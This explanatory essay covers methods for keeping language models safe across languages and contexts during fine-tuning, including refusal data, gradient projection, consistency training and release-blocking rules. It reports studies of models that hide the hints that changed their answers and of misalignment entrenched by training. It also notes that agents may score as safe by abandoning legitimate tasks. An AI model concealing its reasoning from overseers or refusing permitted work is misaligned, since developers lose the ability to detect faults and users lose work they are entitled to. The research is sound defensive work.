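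The next table compares different mixtures in the fine-tuning stage, with the same number of training steps.

| Training data | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

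The 81 refusals account for most of the gain in safety, which suggests that a few examples can help a lot in a context that had none. Replacing the hazard examples with more refusals didn't help the agent avoid attacks, and its completion rate on ordinary tasks was 6.5 points lower than with all three kinds of data.

As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, OS-BLIND can't distinguish an agent that safely finishes a task from one that refuses or fails. This is a serious weakness in a measure of this training, because the user's instructions look harmless and the agent may get some of its score by giving up on legitimate work. The researchers also tested only computer use, so we don't know whether the training made the model's behaviour in chat better or worse.

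### Correcting steps that conflict

Gradient projection, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020, deals directly with a training step that would help one context and harm another. In the earlier example, the gradient was (3, 1) on context A and (-1, 2) on context B, and an ordinary step on A raised B's loss. Projection removes the part of A's gradient that causes this:

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B \rVert^2}\, g_B$$

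The dot product is -1 and the squared length of B's gradient is 5. The corrected gradient is therefore (3, 1) + 0.2 × (-1, 2), or (2.8, 1.4). Its dot product with B's gradient is zero, so to first order the step leaves B's loss unchanged. With a step size of 0.1, A's loss falls by 0.98 instead of 1.0. The correction slows A's improvement only slightly here, but it would slow it more if the gradients were more strongly opposed.

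The developer would get the same corrected gradient by training on both contexts and giving B a fifth of A's weight. If B had two fifths of A's weight, the gradient would be (2.6, 1.8), which would lower B's loss by 0.1 and A's by 0.96. Projection already needs safety data from B to calculate B's gradient, so it usually makes more sense to train on that data than just to avoid harming B. The advantage of projection is that it finds the necessary weight at every step and changes nothing when the gradients don't conflict.

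Projection also requires a separate gradient for each context, which makes training slower. With three or more contexts, removing a conflict with one can create a conflict with another. Projection also can't protect a context that the developer didn't think to include.

Researchers have used projection to reduce conflicts between safety and a model's other tasks or abilities. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* removes the part of the user's task gradient that conflicts with safety. *NeuronGuard* chooses at random whether to correct the task gradient or the safety gradient, so that the same one isn't corrected every time. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses projection to reduce the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities during safety training. Nobody seems to have tested projection on conflicts between safety in one language and safety in another, or between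 safety in chat and safety in tool use.

A simpler way to limit side effects is to penalize changes in the model's answers. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of training on harmless data and concluded that such a penalty limits the loss of safety, but its averages for one dataset suggest otherwise. When trained on school mathematics with the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 11.5% of attacks, compared with 8.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The lowest rate, 6.8%, came from a method that also trained the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. With the most training data, however, that method reached only 60.0% accuracy in mathematics, while inoculation prompting reached 73.5%.

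### Training for consistency

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to one input as it already responds to another that should get the same treatment. In the standard version, the developer samples the model's answer to a plain prompt, then trains it to give the same answer to an altered prompt, such as one with a jailbreak or a hint about which answer the user wants. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that this version defended against jailbreaks better than training the model to match its internal activations between the two prompts, though matching activations had almost no effect on refusals of harmless requests.

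When the contexts are different languages, the two inputs can be a request and its translation. *MPO* (2025) measures how strongly a model prefers safe answers to harmful ones in its best language, then trains it to prefer them as strongly in other languages. In a comparison in *Who Bridges Safety?*, MPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average attack success rate across five languages on MultiJail from 34.9% to 6.2%. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses safety-related requests in ten languages and needs no answers from outside the model.

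Making a model behave consistently across languages can spread bad behaviour as easily as good. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gives more harmful answers in English than it does on average in other languages. Making it behave in every language as it does in English could make it less safe in many of them.

In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen with knowledge questions. They trained a model to answer consistently in English and Swahili, using weights to control how much its answers in each language could change. The table shows the changes in points.

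| Language allowed to change more | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Swahili | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | -4.8 | +2.3 | +9.8 |
| English | -11.7 | +0.2 | +10.1 |
| Swahili | About the same | +4.2 | +7.2 |

The training that made answers most consistent also reduced accuracy the most. Keeping the model's English answers nearly fixed gave the best results in both languages, because the model already knew far more in English. To apply this to safety, a developer would first have to find out in which language the model behaves most safely, which may differ between kinds of harm.

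Liu and colleagues also warn that strict consistency can erase legitimate differences between cultures. The same applies to differences between countries' laws, such as those on copyright.

Consistency training is riskier still if the model already has a hidden fault. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tested seven methods on 108 models trained to misbehave in various ways. The results varied greatly, and some forms of misbehaviour became worse.

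Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found what looks like negative transfer from consistency training. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to ignore one kind of misleading hint in multiple-choice questions, then tested it on five other kinds. The standard method worked on the trained kind, but it made the model significantly more likely to follow the only kind spread over several turns of conversation. The model also became less likely to mention a hint that had changed its answer, which would make the problem harder for a developer to notice.

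Their alternative matches only how often a model does something, and leaves it free to explain itself in any way. It rewards each sampled answer by this formula:

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour in the context being trained, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the share in the reference context. $T$ is 1 if the answer being scored shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a developer applied this to a model that refused 60% of harmful requests in Swahili and 95% in English. A refusal in Swahili would get a reward of 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14, and a harmful answer would get −0.21. If the model refused only 25% in English, the signs would reverse, and the training would reward harmful answers in Swahili.

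The developer can avoid this by choosing the target more carefully. For harmful requests, the target could be the highest refusal rate in any context, and for harmless ones the lowest. Imran and colleagues didn't test their method on refusals. They tested it on misleading hints, where on average it reduced both models' bias on kinds of hint they hadn't been trained on. It needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for the standard method, but it took more compute because it sampled 128 answers to each version of a question.

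### Blocking a release

None of these methods is certain to work, so a developer could also refuse to release any model that is less safe than its predecessor in even one context. Taken literally, this rule would block almost every release. If a model's safety hadn't changed in any of 20 contexts, each measured attack success rate would still have roughly an even chance of rising, and the chance that none rose would be about one in a million.

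A workable rule needs a margin. For example, the developer might require strong evidence that ASR has risen by less than 2 percentage points in every context. Suppose the true rate is 5% for both models in all 20 contexts, and the developer accepts at most a 5% chance of passing a context where ASR has risen by 2 points. The developer would then need about 3,700 harmful requests per context to give an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing every test. That is 74,000 requests for each model, though using the same requests for both can reduce the number.

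The same rule should cover refusals of harmless requests. The developer should also compare each new model with both the latest release and the safest earlier one. Otherwise, five releases could each make a context 1.5 points worse and all pass, adding 7.5 points in total. Contexts that were already unsafe also need an upper limit on ASR, because a rule against getting worse doesn't improve them.

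Even a careful rule will sometimes block a better model. For example, a strict rule would have blocked the newer version of Grok because it gave more harmful answers in Amharic, even though it had also become better at refusing in that language. The developer could allow exceptions after a review by people who speak the language, but a company in a hurry to release a model may grant them too easily.

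The biggest drawback is probably delay. Suppose new training makes a model safer in English but less safe in Swahili, as in the invented transfer matrix. If the developer blocks the new model until more Swahili data is available, English speakers have to keep using the old model, which is less safe in English. The developer could release the new model for English and keep the old one for Swahili, but would then have to decide which model should answer someone who writes in both languages.
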